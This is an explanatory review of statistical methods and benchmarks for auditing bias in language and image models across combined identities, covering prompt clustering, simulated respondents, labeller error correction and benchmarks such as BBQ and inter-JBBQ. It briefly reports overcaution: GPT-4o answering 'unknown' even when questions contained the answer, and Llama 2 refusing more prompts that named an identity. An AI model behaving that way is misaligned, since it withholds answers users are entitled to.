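New prompts add little if they closely resemble the old ones. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, deal with this by grouping similar prompts:

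1. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places prompts with similar meanings close together.
2. A clustering method groups nearby prompts. The researchers don't fix the number of groups in advance but let the results indicate which numbers are plausible.
3. The model assumes one success rate for all the prompts in a group.
4. The overall rate gives each group equal weight, so twenty near-copies of one prompt count no more than a single unusual one.

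The tests used two small models and four sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave. Predictions improved by 4% to 73%, and treating every prompt as independent had overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, an auditor's 50 prompts would count as only nine independent ones. If the correlation of 0.2 held within each group of prompts, the ceiling would then fall from 250 stories to about 45. The equal weighting is a choice, though, and an auditor may want to count all twenty versions of a request if users really do write that many.

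Even varied prompts test a model only on the kinds of task they include. One benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

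### Hierarchical models of prompts

An auditor who already has clustered data can at least report the uncertainty honestly. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, apply partial pooling to the nested structure of AI evaluations, in which repeated runs belong to questions and questions belong to subjects. For the running example, a simple version would be

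log-odds of a subordinate role = overall level + group effect + prompt effect,

where the prompt effects follow a bell curve whose width the model estimates from the data. If that width is large and there are few prompts, the interval for the overall rate stays wide however many stories each prompt produced. An auditor who wants to compare groups should also let the group effect vary by prompt. Otherwise the model assumes that the gap is the same everywhere, and its interval for the gap will be too narrow.

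Luettgau and colleagues found that ordinary error bars were narrower than the intervals from their statistical models. They also found that a bell curve was the wrong shape for results on GAIA, a test in which AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, because agents usually passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. They therefore switched to a beta-binomial model, which allows many rates near 0% and 100%. Stories could show the same pattern if some prompts nearly always put a group in the subordinate role and others never do.

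*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that saves money by cutting repeated runs that add nothing. It calculates a 97% credible interval for each question as results arrive and stops repeating the question once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. It stops testing a whole group of questions when the interval for their average is narrow enough. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, this removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.6 points. An auditor looking for a rare but serious harm would want the software's safeguard for estimated rates below 1%, which requires an interval five times narrower so that rare events have more runs in which to appear.

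Pilditch's method calculates the group figure by averaging the estimated rates for the prompts tested. A narrow interval therefore means that the auditor knows the rate for those prompts, but the rate for new prompts may still be very uncertain. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The method is best suited to finding where repeating prompts is pointless, so that the auditor can test new ones instead.

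When prompts are expensive to write and check, some repetition is still worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs per prompt, which can be written as

√((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a prompt/cost of an output).

If a prompt costs as much as 25 stories and the correlation between stories from the same prompt is 0.2, the best number of stories per prompt is ten. The recommended pilot study uses two or three runs per prompt, because an auditor can't estimate the correlation from one run per prompt.

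### Simulated members of small groups

An auditor can't learn from more generated stories how members of a group would judge them, or how the model's picture of the group compares with what its members think. Both require asking members, and small groups have few to ask. A single round of a major US survey panel includes roughly thirty Black Republicans, while a language model can generate answers for a thousand simulated ones from one request.

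Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested how well simulated survey answers match real ones. They used 15 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 2,524 to 10,221 American respondents. They gave eight models descriptions with one, two or three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, education, religion and political party. In the main method, the model estimated how 1,000 imaginary people who fit the description would divide among the possible answers to a question. The study produced 21 million simulated distributions of answers and compared them with the real answers from every combination of attributes that had at least 20 respondents.

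The researchers looked at the model's errors because accuracy alone would not show whether it used both parts of a description such as "Black Republican". The invented figures below show how a model's simulated percentages might differ from the real ones on a question with three possible answers.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for Black respondents | +10 | −10 | 0 |
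| Error for Republicans | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two errors | +10 | 0 | −10 |

Real opinions are nearly additive, so a model that combined both identities should make both errors at once, and its error for Black Republicans should look like the bottom row. If the model ignored party, its error should look like the top row. For each pair of identities and each question, the researchers compared the direction of the actual error with each single-identity error and with their sum. A single-identity error matched better than the sum in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

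### Calibrating against known answers

That percentage means little on its own, because a single identity has two chances to match and the sum has only one. When the two single-identity errors point in similar directions, random variation determines whether one of them or the sum matches better. There is no way to know in advance what percentage a perfectly additive model would score.

The researchers therefore built artificial cases in which they knew the truth. In one set, the error for each pair was the sum of GPT-4o-mini's two single errors plus noise, which they took from the differences between repeated runs. In the other set, it was just one of the single errors plus noise. A single identity "won" 40.3% of the time in the additive set and 84.3% in the other. GPT-4o-mini's real score was 78.4%, which places it

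(78.4 − 40.3)/(84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

of the way from full combination to using one identity only. With noise measured separately for each model, all eight fell between 0.83 and 0.95.

Raw similarity scores would also have overstated the support for combination, because GPT-4o-mini makes some of the same mistakes for everyone. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the model's error for a pair of identities had a median similarity of 0.94 to the sum of its errors for the two identities separately. Its similarity to the error for a randomly chosen, unrelated identity was already 0.84.

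Adding a third identity had almost no effect. The sum of all three errors was the best match in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with the 67% expected from a perfectly additive model and the 7% expected from one that dropped identities.

The obvious fixes did not work. Simulating one person at a time or reading the models' probabilities directly made little difference. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, left its score at about 79%, and the same prompts made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, scored 79% and 78%, though the researchers tested them on only two of the 15 waves.

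### Which identity the models drop

A model would lose less if it kept the identity with the greater effect on real opinion, but the models did so in only 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% by chance. Race and religion had the strongest effects on real answers, yet models dropped them most often relative to their importance. The five models with full data kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence warranted, religion 5 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often.

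GPT-4o-mini dropped the minority labels "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian", "Jewish" and "atheist" far more often than their influence warranted, and kept "white" more often. The researchers could compare versions from before and after the final stages of training for two open models, and in both, the earlier version already neglected race and religion. Later training to make the models helpful and inoffensive therefore doesn't seem to have caused most of this neglect.

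After the researchers allowed for sampling error in the small groups of real respondents, the models did no worse on rare combinations, such as Republican atheists, than on common ones. Rare combinations had at first appeared to have the largest errors, mostly because of this sampling error. The models fail on common combinations too, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by simulating only typical people.

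### What the real respondents show

The survey data is also relevant to the dispute over whether harms exceed the sum of their parts, though it concerns opinions, not harms. In cells with at least 100 people, the researchers made the same kind of comparison using how far each group's answers differed from the national average. The sum of two identities predicted this difference better than the better single identity in 44% of comparisons. The figure would be 49% for a perfectly additive population with the same sampling error. For GPT-4o-mini it was 9%, and would be 30% if the model were perfectly additive.

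Real opinion is thus close to additive, yet groups with three identities were 2.5 times as distinctive as groups with one. Distinctiveness is the squared distance from the national average, so the distance itself was about 1.6 times as large. Additive effects alone can explain this, because the squared distance triples if three identities each shift opinion by the same amount in unrelated directions.

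Near-additivity on average doesn't rule out exceptions, and the study provides no evidence about groups with fewer than 20 respondents in a wave. It covers only Americans answering closed questions in English, several years before the models were trained. The prompts didn't specify a year, so some of the models' errors may reflect real changes in opinion. The descriptions were also only lists of attributes. Models might combine identities better if given a long interview with a real person, but those interviews would have to be conducted first.

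### Why simulated raters don't solve the problem

Suppose an auditor can't find enough older Native American women to rate a set of stories, so they ask a language model to rate the stories as an older Native American woman would. Going by the survey results, the model would probably respond much as it would for an older person or for a woman, and the Native American part of the description would be the most likely to have no effect. A thousand simulated ratings would give a very narrow confidence interval around an answer that might be badly wrong.

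Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested opinions, not judgements of harm, so applying their results to harm is an extrapolation. But an auditor could only show that simulated judgements were accurate by comparing them with real ones from the same group, which are the missing data. Asking the model repeatedly wouldn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one AI judge were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

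Real answers from larger groups are a better substitute than simulated ones. Rennard and Xypolopoulos predicted the answers of people with two identities by adding up the real differences for each identity. This put about 6% of respondents in the wrong answer category, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini's simulation. Part of that advantage came from using the same people for the prediction and the test. When they used separate halves of the sample, the error was about 11%, still below the difference that sampling error alone produces between two halves. They recommend requiring any simulation to beat multilevel regression with poststratification, the pooling method survey researchers already use.

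Simulation can't easily replace even a very small sample of real people. For Republican atheists, the simulation misplaced about 18% of respondents after allowing for sampling error. A random sample of twenty real people would typically misplace about 15% on a question with four equally popular answers. GPT-5.5's errors were about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, so newer models may be more accurate than a sample of twenty. But recruiting eighty people would halve the sample's error. Simulating more people, even eighty thousand, would not reduce the model's bias.

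## Can auditors tell which group an output depicts?

Every estimate so far assumes that the auditor knows which cell an output belongs to, which is usually true when the prompt names the group. Otherwise, the auditor has to infer the group from a face, a first name or a few words of description, usually with a program called a labeller. Labellers make mistakes, which distort the figures for rare groups most.

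### How false flags inflate a small group

Suppose a group appears in 1% of 10,000 generated images. A labeller correctly flags 90% of those 100 images and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. That makes 90 + 198 = 288 flagged images, of which 31% depict the group. An auditor who relied on these labels would estimate the group's share of the output at 2.9%, nearly three times its true share.

If a group appeared in half of the images, the same labeller would flag 46% of all images, so it would barely distort that group's figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for the share at which misses and false flags cancel out. With these error rates, that share is 17%. The labeller overstates every group below it and understates every group above it, so a lopsided model looks more balanced than it is. If the model left a group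 out, the labeller would still flag 200 images, and the auditor might not notice the omission.

False flags also obscure how a model portrays the group, because most of the people in the 288 flagged images belong to other groups. If half of the group's members have subordinate roles, compared with 20% of everyone else, the rate among the flagged images is only 29%. Auditors would then measure a gap of about 9 percentage points instead of 30. Inferring race from first names, as Shieh and colleagues did, carries a similar risk.

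Intersectional audits are especially vulnerable to labelling errors, because an image is assigned to the right group only if the labeller gets every attribute right. If a labeller is 95% accurate on each of three attributes and its errors are independent, it assigns only about 86% of images to the right group.

Labelling errors can distort audits of even common groups. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators and compared their labels with those of automatic labellers. One automatic labeller was about 97% accurate on gender, but its estimate of a gender's share of the faces was still off by 5% of the true value. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, smaller than that error. Correcting for the labeller's known error rates reduced the error to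 0.6%, but the researchers tested this correction only on attributes with two values.

### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978. Let *s* be the share of the group's images that the labeller catches, and *f* the share of other images that it wrongly flags. Then

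flagged share = *s* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, or 1%, which is correct.

The flagged share of a small group is only slightly larger than *f*, so a small error in *f* can change the estimate a lot. If the labeller flagged 1% of other people's images instead of 2%, the same 288 flags would imply a true share of 2.1%. If it flagged 3%, the formula would give −0.1%, which is impossible.

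In practice, the auditor has to estimate *s* and *f* from hand-labelled images. With 100 such images of the group and 500 of other people, the corrected share has a standard error of 0.73 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, so the auditor can't tell whether the group is missing or appears at more than twice its true rate. Generating unlimited images would reduce the standard error only to 0.71 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from *f*.

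Edwards and colleagues' own example has this problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. A large survey doesn't help if the error rates are uncertain. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey of 61,075 people in which about 5% tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The corrected figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, depending on where the test's false-positive rate lay within its published range.

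For very rare groups, an auditor may do better without the correction. In the image example, getting the standard error down to 0.2 points with the correction would require people to label more than 6,000 images from outside the group, even with unlimited generated images. Without the correction, they could label a random sample of about 2,500 of the model's images and count those that depict the group.

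A third method, prediction-powered inference, uses both kinds of label. It starts with the share that people found in the random sample, then adjusts it according to whether the labeller flags a larger or smaller share of the full output than of that sample. With the best possible adjustment, about 1,800 hand-labelled images would be enough.

A labeller of faces may make different mistakes on different image generators, so auditors who save money by measuring its error rates once and reusing them for every model risk misleading results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates this problem with AI graders that mark other models' exam answers. One grader's value of *s* − *f* was 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the less accurate model appear more accurate,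 with high apparent confidence.

### Eight models and no named identity

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked eight image models for portraits of "a person" and collected 1,000 faces from each. They also collected faces for six emotions. FairFace, a widely used labeller, estimated each person's age, gender and race.

Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with about 5.3% of the world's population by the researchers' estimate. In four models there were none. False flags can't explain a count of zero, so it is stronger evidence of omission than a low but positive count.

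However, those four models produced hardly any Black faces of either gender, so an audit of race alone would have found the problem. Among the other models, FLUX, Qwen and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced fewer young Black women than their own shares of young, female and Black faces would predict. FLUX produced 19 when 25 were expected, Qwen produced 17 when 21 were expected, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced 6 when 23 were expected. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5's shortfall is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Wan2.1 produced 64, more than the world population would predict.

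The labeller did so poorly on Indian and Latino faces that the researchers merged both with Middle Eastern faces into "Others". *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar problem with FairFace, which often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. A better labeller may not solve this. The 19 people whom Wei and colleagues asked to label faces identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but often confused the three merged groups with one another. This audit could not detect whether a model drew many Indian people and no Latinos.

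### Attributes that no labeller can read

Some attributes can't be reliably identified from a picture. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, Kay and colleagues, 2021) describes sexual orientation and gender identity as "frequently missing, unknown or fundamentally unmeasurable". Generated portraits add a further problem because the people in them are invented. A woman standing alone in such a portrait has no true sexual orientation for the labeller to get right or wrong, so error rates are undefined and the correction can't be used.

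Wei and colleagues limit their claims about gender to appearance. Their labels describe whether a face looks male or female by common visual conventions, not how anyone identifies. An audit that uses such labels can't count non-binary people, even with more accurate software.

Caste and many disabilities are also hard to identify because the visible clues are often stereotypes. If an auditor identifies Dalits by their poor clothing, the audit will find that the model portrays Dalits as poor. If a labeller recognises disability only by a wheelchair, a model that draws every disabled person in a wheelchair will seem more inclusive than one that shows them in more varied ways. A program that guessed caste or sexual orientation could also be used against real people.

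Auditors sometimes don't have to guess when the output is text, because a story may mention a man's husband or say that a character is deaf. An auditor can count such statements, but should record other characters as "not stated" instead of assuming that they are straight or not disabled.

### Changing one attribute and watching the others

An auditor can also name one attribute in the prompt and see what happens to the rest. BiasConnect, which Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bias Connect*, does this for 26 occupations and eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and setting. To see how ethnicity affects gender in pictures of athletes, it takes four steps:

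1. The image model draws 48 pictures of "an athlete", then 48 for each of six ethnicities, such as "a South Asian athlete".
2. A vision model, MiniGPT-v2, answers multiple-choice questions about each person, including their gender.
3. The program measures how far the gender mix in the original pictures is from an even split, or from another target that the auditor chooses.
4. It combines the pictures of all six ethnicities in equal numbers and measures that distance again.

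The distance is the smallest amount of rearranging that would turn one distribution into the other. The result, called intersectional sensitivity, is

distance before − distance after.

The follow-up, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), uses scores from −1 to 1. A negative score means that making ethnicity more varied made gender less balanced. In one example, athletes scored −0.40, which is the score that a rise in the share of men from 60% to 80% would give. South Asian athletes were mostly men.

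The researchers tested five image models, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and also analysed existing images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They checked the scores using ITI-GEN, a separate method for making images more varied. When ITI-GEN reduced one bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4, another got worse in 29.4% of cases. The scores predicted these side effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the first paper and 0.65 in the follow-up.

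The follow-up also introduced InterMit, which uses the scores to decide which attribute to vary next. InterMit left an average bias of 0.33, where zero means no bias, and varied an average of 2.4 attributes, compared with 0.52 and 3.2 for ITI-GEN. The comparison somewhat favours InterMit, because ITI-GEN was not built to handle more than three attributes at once.

The score describes how biases affect each other, but it can miss bias against a particular combination of groups. If every white athlete were a man and every Black athlete a woman, the combined pictures would be half male and half female, and gender would appear balanced. The first paper includes a significance test that would detect this pattern, but the follow-up relies on the score alone.

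Labelling errors also remain a problem. When the researchers randomly replaced 5% of the vision model's answers with wrong ones, the scores changed by 10% on average, and replacing 10% changed them by 17.3%. An earlier study found that the same vision model had an 18% error rate, though Shukla and colleagues expect their simpler questions to produce fewer errors. Real errors also tend to follow a pattern, as with FairFace and Hispanic faces, and could distort the scores more than random ones. For disability, the program checks only for blindness, hearing aids and wheelchairs, and records everyone else as "fit".

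### Disability in 17 image models

In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) present INCLUDE-BENCH, a benchmark mainly about disability. They generated 20 images for each of 352 prompts with each of 17 models, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, for a total of 119,680 images. The prompts describe people as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, or mention no impairment. Some add a place or an activity, such as reading a book.

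The benchmark crosses disability with other attributes in two ways. First, 96 prompts combine the disability terms and the no-impairment baseline with a gender, an age or a race, as in "a disabled woman" or "a disabled Asian person". No prompt combines disability with two of these, so the benchmark never asks for an older disabled Asian woman. Second, a vision model reads the age, gender and race of the people in the images, and the researchers calculate

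ratio = a combination's frequency in images for a disability term ÷ its frequency in images with no impairment mentioned.

| People depicted | Average ratio across seven disability terms | Ratio for "mobility impaired" |
|---|---|---|
| Older white women | 8.2 | 19.6 |
| Older white men | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Older Asian men | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Young white women | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Young Asian men | 0.35 | 0.10 |

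Asking for a disabled person made the models draw far more older people, especially older white people. In every model, prompts for disabled or mobility-impaired people mostly produced images with wheelchairs. The models often showed men in wheelchairs in public places, but more often showed women in wheelchairs at home.

Age seems to explain much of the table, since all three older groups became more common and both young groups became less common. Under "mobility impaired", the ratio for older white women is twice that for older white men. This might be an interaction, but Lichtenberg and colleagues don't compare the ratios with what age, gender and race would predict separately. They list ratios for only the ten most common combinations, in which every woman is white, so the list omits the rarest groups, which most need an intersectional audit.

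The labeller might also contribute to the result. If the vision model tends to judge the same person as older in a wheelchair than in an ordinary chair, the ratios for older people will be too high. The researchers acknowledge that their vision models may be biased and that no disabled people rated the images. They also left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are harder to see, although cognitive impairments are more common than mobility impairments in the US figures they cite.

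### Naming the group or leaving it out

When the prompt names a group, auditors can study its portrayal with little labelling error. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses this design to test whether image models make young people of one race look older and more sexualised than those of another. The prompts stated each person's race, so the 192 human raters only had to judge apparent age and clothing.

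Models don't always draw what the prompt asks for, as the Black girls who made characters with ChatGPT found. But this usually causes a much smaller error than when the prompt doesn't name the group. Suppose the model ignores the group's name in 10% of images. If the true subordinate rates are again 50% for the group and 20% for everyone else, the measured rate for the group is 47%, compared with 29% in the example that relied on a labeller.

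A prompt that names a group can't show whether the model would otherwise leave that group out, because the auditor has already included it. Naming a group can also change a model's behaviour. Llama 2, for example, refused many more prompts when they specified an identity. The results therefore describe what happens when users mention the group, which they may rarely do.

Leaving identity out of the prompt shows what users get by default, including which groups are missing, but auditors must then infer identity from the outputs and can mislabel it. It also yields few examples of rare groups. BiasConnect and INCLUDE-BENCH name one or two attributes in the prompt and use a vision model to identify the others, so their results for the unnamed attributes still depend on that model's labels.

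Prompts that name an identity can help to measure that labeller's errors. Wei and colleagues generated 100 images for each combination of gender, race and age, and compared FairFace's labels with the identities in the prompts. This takes much less work than labelling by hand, but it counts a correct label as an error whenever the image doesn't match the prompt. It could also make the labeller look too accurate, since a model prompted for "a young Asian female" may produce a more stereotypical face than it would without a named identity, and stereotypical faces are easier to label. People should therefore check some of the images generated without a named identity.

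## What current bias benchmarks miss and how to build better ones

A benchmark is a standard test that many people can run on many models. It makes results comparable, but it can only find what its items are able to reveal. A bias benchmark can miss compounded harm in five ways:

- It never combines attributes, so it has items about women and items about Black people but none about Black women.
- It combines only a few pairs of attributes, such as race and gender.
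- It combines attributes but reports a single average, which hides the groups that fare worst.
- It offers fixed answers that reflect stereotypes its designers already knew about.
- It compares a combination only with each attribute on its own, which can't separate an interaction from two biases that add up.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Early benchmarks compared the probabilities a model assigned to different sentences. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. A model counts as biased if it tends to give the stereotypical continuation a higher probability than the contradictory one.

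*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) uses pairs of nearly identical sentences about different groups. *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training* (2024) lists nine kinds of bias, including age, disability, religion, race and gender. But neither combines attributes, so neither has data on a group such as older Native American women.

The items also vary in quality. When the CrowS-Pairs researchers had crowd workers check samples from both benchmarks, 80% of CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% of StereoSet examples. Researchers still use StereoSet, for example in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). IndiBias, an Indian successor to CrowS-Pairs, does include combinations such as gender and caste, as Arimanda and Muthiah (2026) note in *Invisible Influences*.

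### HolisticBias

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark called HolisticBias. It has 594 descriptions of people, such as "Deaf" and "Catholic", in 13 categories. More than two dozen people, including members of Black, Latino, Asian American and LGBTQ communities, helped expand the list. A program combines the descriptions with nouns such as "grandmother" in 26 sentence templates to produce about 460,000 prompts.

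Ten of the nouns refer to women, so each description has 260 prompts about women, which is a reasonable number. But gender is almost the only attribute the benchmark combines with others. For example, no prompt describes someone as both Black and disabled. The main scores also average over the nouns when comparing descriptions, so they don't show whether a model treats disabled women differently from disabled men.

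The benchmark is strong because it lets models reply freely. A program sorts the replies into 217 styles, and the score measures how much the mix of styles varies between descriptions. This approach revealed a harm that a list of known stereotypes might have missed. BlenderBot 2.0, an early chatbot from Meta, replied "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentioned being an autistic dad or a woman who is hard of hearing.

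The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls HolisticBias particularly suited to finding intersectional biases, but Smith and colleagues, who created it, list its lack of paired descriptions such as "homeless and disabled" as a limitation. Pairing every description with every other would create about 176,000 pairs and, with the same nouns and templates, 137 million prompts, so any benchmark of this kind has to choose which combinations to test.

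### BBQ

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. Of the 58,492 questions, 15,960 combine race with gender and 11,160 combine race with social class. In one, a Black man and then a white woman approach the narrator, and the model has to say which of them was trying to buy drugs. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the question includes a further sentence that settles the matter. The bias score is

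2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1.

The bias score is 0 when stereotyped answers are as common as answers that go against the stereotype, and 1 when every answer follows the stereotype. For questions that don't give enough information to answer, the researchers multiply the score by the model's error rate, so a model that nearly always answers "unknown" scores close to 0.

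Each combined stereotype has three comparisons. For a stereotype about Black men, for example, the questions might compare a Black man with a Black woman, with an Asian man and with an Asian woman. Parrish and colleagues expected a model with an intersectional bias to favour the stereotyped answer in all three.

Separate race and gender biases could together produce a model's preference for a Black man over an Asian woman, without any interaction between them. To test for an interaction, an auditor would have to measure the model's preferences in log-odds and add its preference for the Black man over a Black woman to its preference for him over an Asian man. If there is no interaction, the sum should equal its preference for him over the Asian woman. A different sum would suggest an interaction.

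The 2021 results were inconsistent, and Parrish and colleagues could not conclude that the models responded to combined identities. Their data were also limited, despite the many questions, because each of the two combined categories has only 25 templates. If answers from the same template had a correlation of 0.2, the 15,960 questions on race and gender would provide no more information than 125 independent questions. The questions about a single stereotype, which usually come from about two templates, would provide no more information than ten.

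Many people who use BBQ don't examine its questions about combined attributes. Boufaied and colleagues list 16 earlier studies that used BBQ or a version of it, and identify only five that did. When a developer publishes only an overall BBQ score, readers can't tell how the model did on those questions either.

### Newer models on BBQ

Boufaied and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on BBQ's questions that combine race with gender or class. They kept only questions in which the two people differ in both attributes, which left 5,232 on race and gender and 2,880 on race and class. This removed the comparisons that could show whether an answer depended on race, on the other attribute or on the combination.

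When a question lacked the necessary information, five of the models correctly answered "unknown" at least about 99% of the time for race and gender, and 82% to 91% of the time for race and class. Llama 3, the smallest model, did so only 24% and 46% of the time, respectively. The other five gave almost no wrong answers to analyse on the race and gender questions.

The clearest sign of bias came from race and class questions that included the answer. The models were right 72% to 80% of the time when the answer fitted a stereotype, but 58% to 67% when it contradicted one.

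The corresponding results for race and gender are hard to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias score of 0.99, meaning almost every answer followed a stereotype, yet it answered 92% of the questions correctly. BBQ is designed so that the correct answer contradicts the stereotype half the time. With that balance, a model this accurate could not score above 0.16. For all six models, the reported accuracy on questions whose correct answer contradicts a stereotype also equals the bias score. The analysis may contain an error, or the remaining questions may be badly unbalanced. Either would cast doubt on the finding that five models did better when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype.

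The researchers also asked each model 448 questions, repeating each question 20 times. On average, five models gave their most common answer at least 97% of the time, and Llama 3 did so 73% of the time. But a single run can miss occasional stereotyping. Of the 448 questions, 112 asked who did something bad without giving enough information to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a stereotyped answer to any of these. GPT-4o gave one at least once for 5 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 12 and Llama 3 for all 112. When the wording was neutral or positive, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a stereotyped answer at least once for 5 of 112 questions.

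### inter-JBBQ

*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts BBQ's format to Japan and combines more attributes. Its benchmark, inter-JBBQ, uses nine, including nationality, salary, education and sexual orientation. Two sociologists and a computer scientist wrote questions about renting a home, finding a spouse, academic research and everyday etiquette.

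The setting and the added attributes both changed the answers. Given a question about humanities PhDs that didn't include enough information to answer, one version of the Japanese model Swallow chose a woman over a man. It chose the man when both were from the United States, and the woman again when both also earned 5 million yen.

A few answers like these could easily be due to chance. The benchmark has 1,400 pairs of questions from only eight templates, and Yanaka and colleagues acknowledge that it has too few questions per combination for statistical analysis. They report accuracy mainly by topic and by number of attributes, which hides differences between groups.

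GPT-4o's results also show why caution is not the same as fairness. It was right 99.9% of the time when the correct answer was "unknown", but only 57.9% of the time when the question contained the answer. On etiquette questions that contained the answer, its accuracy fell to 22.1%, below the one-third expected from guessing. It probably kept answering "unknown" when it had enough information to choose.

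### HInter

*HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) alters existing film reviews and legal documents by replacing words linked to race, gender or body, either one at a time or two together, and checks whether the model classifies the text differently. It discards new texts whose grammatical structure differs too much from the original, which removed about 98% of them.

In tests of 18 models, changing two attributes together altered the answer in 14.61% of cases. In 16.62% of those cases, neither change altered the answer on its own. These "hidden" errors made up about 2.4% of all double changes. For GPT-3.5, they made up 18% of errors. For example, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on one film review from negative to positive only when both "people" became "trans women" and "British" became "Pakistani".

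Effects that only add up can also produce hidden errors, just as 0.3 and 0.3 each round to 0 but their sum rounds to 1, so the 16.62% doesn't measure interaction. To interpret the figure, an auditor would also need to know how often two neutral word changes produce hidden errors. Some of the changes tested aren't really about identity, such as replacing "cute" with "manly" in a description of the cartoon film *The Aristocats*.

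Souani and colleagues report their main results by model and dataset, not by group. Their tasks are all text classification, so they don't test how a model would depict people.

### Open-ended tests with little data

Open-ended tests don't limit models to fixed answers, but they can still be too small. Arimanda and Muthiah had five models answer questions in the role of six characters, such as a Black woman with a disability in corporate America. Each model answered five questions five times per character, for a total of 25 answers. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.2, those 25 answers would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

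No two characters differ in only one attribute, so the comparison can't show which attribute or combination of attributes changed an answer. Arimanda and Muthiah describe their collection of test sentences as a proof of concept.

The six main benchmarks compare as follows.

| Benchmark | Attributes it combines | Data per combination | How it can miss compounded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | None | None | No combinations, fixed answers |
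| CrowS-Pairs | None | None | No combinations, fixed answers |
| HolisticBias | Gender with one description | 260 prompts for women | Few combinations, averages over gender |
| BBQ | Race with gender, race with class | About two templates per stereotype | Few combinations, averages over groups, fixed answers, no comparison with the sum |
| inter-JBBQ | Several of nine attributes | Too few questions for statistical tests | Averages over groups, fixed answers, no comparison with the sum |
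| HInter | Pairs from race, gender and body | Depends on the source texts | Few combinations, averages over groups, no comparison with the sum |

### When a test looks like a test

These benchmarks usually state a person's identity outright, although BBQ sometimes uses names. A model may have learned to respond carefully to such labels. To examine this, *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday moral dilemmas. Each dilemma involved four people, one for each combination of two genders and two races, such as an Asian man, a Hispanic man, an Asian woman and a Hispanic woman. One version stated their identities, and another made the model work them out from a logic puzzle.

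With the hardest puzzles, decisions against the person in the dilemma became 4.4 percentage points more common on average, while decisions in the person's favour rose by 0.9 points. The shift persisted when the researchers counted only cases where the model had identified everyone correctly. Three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction.

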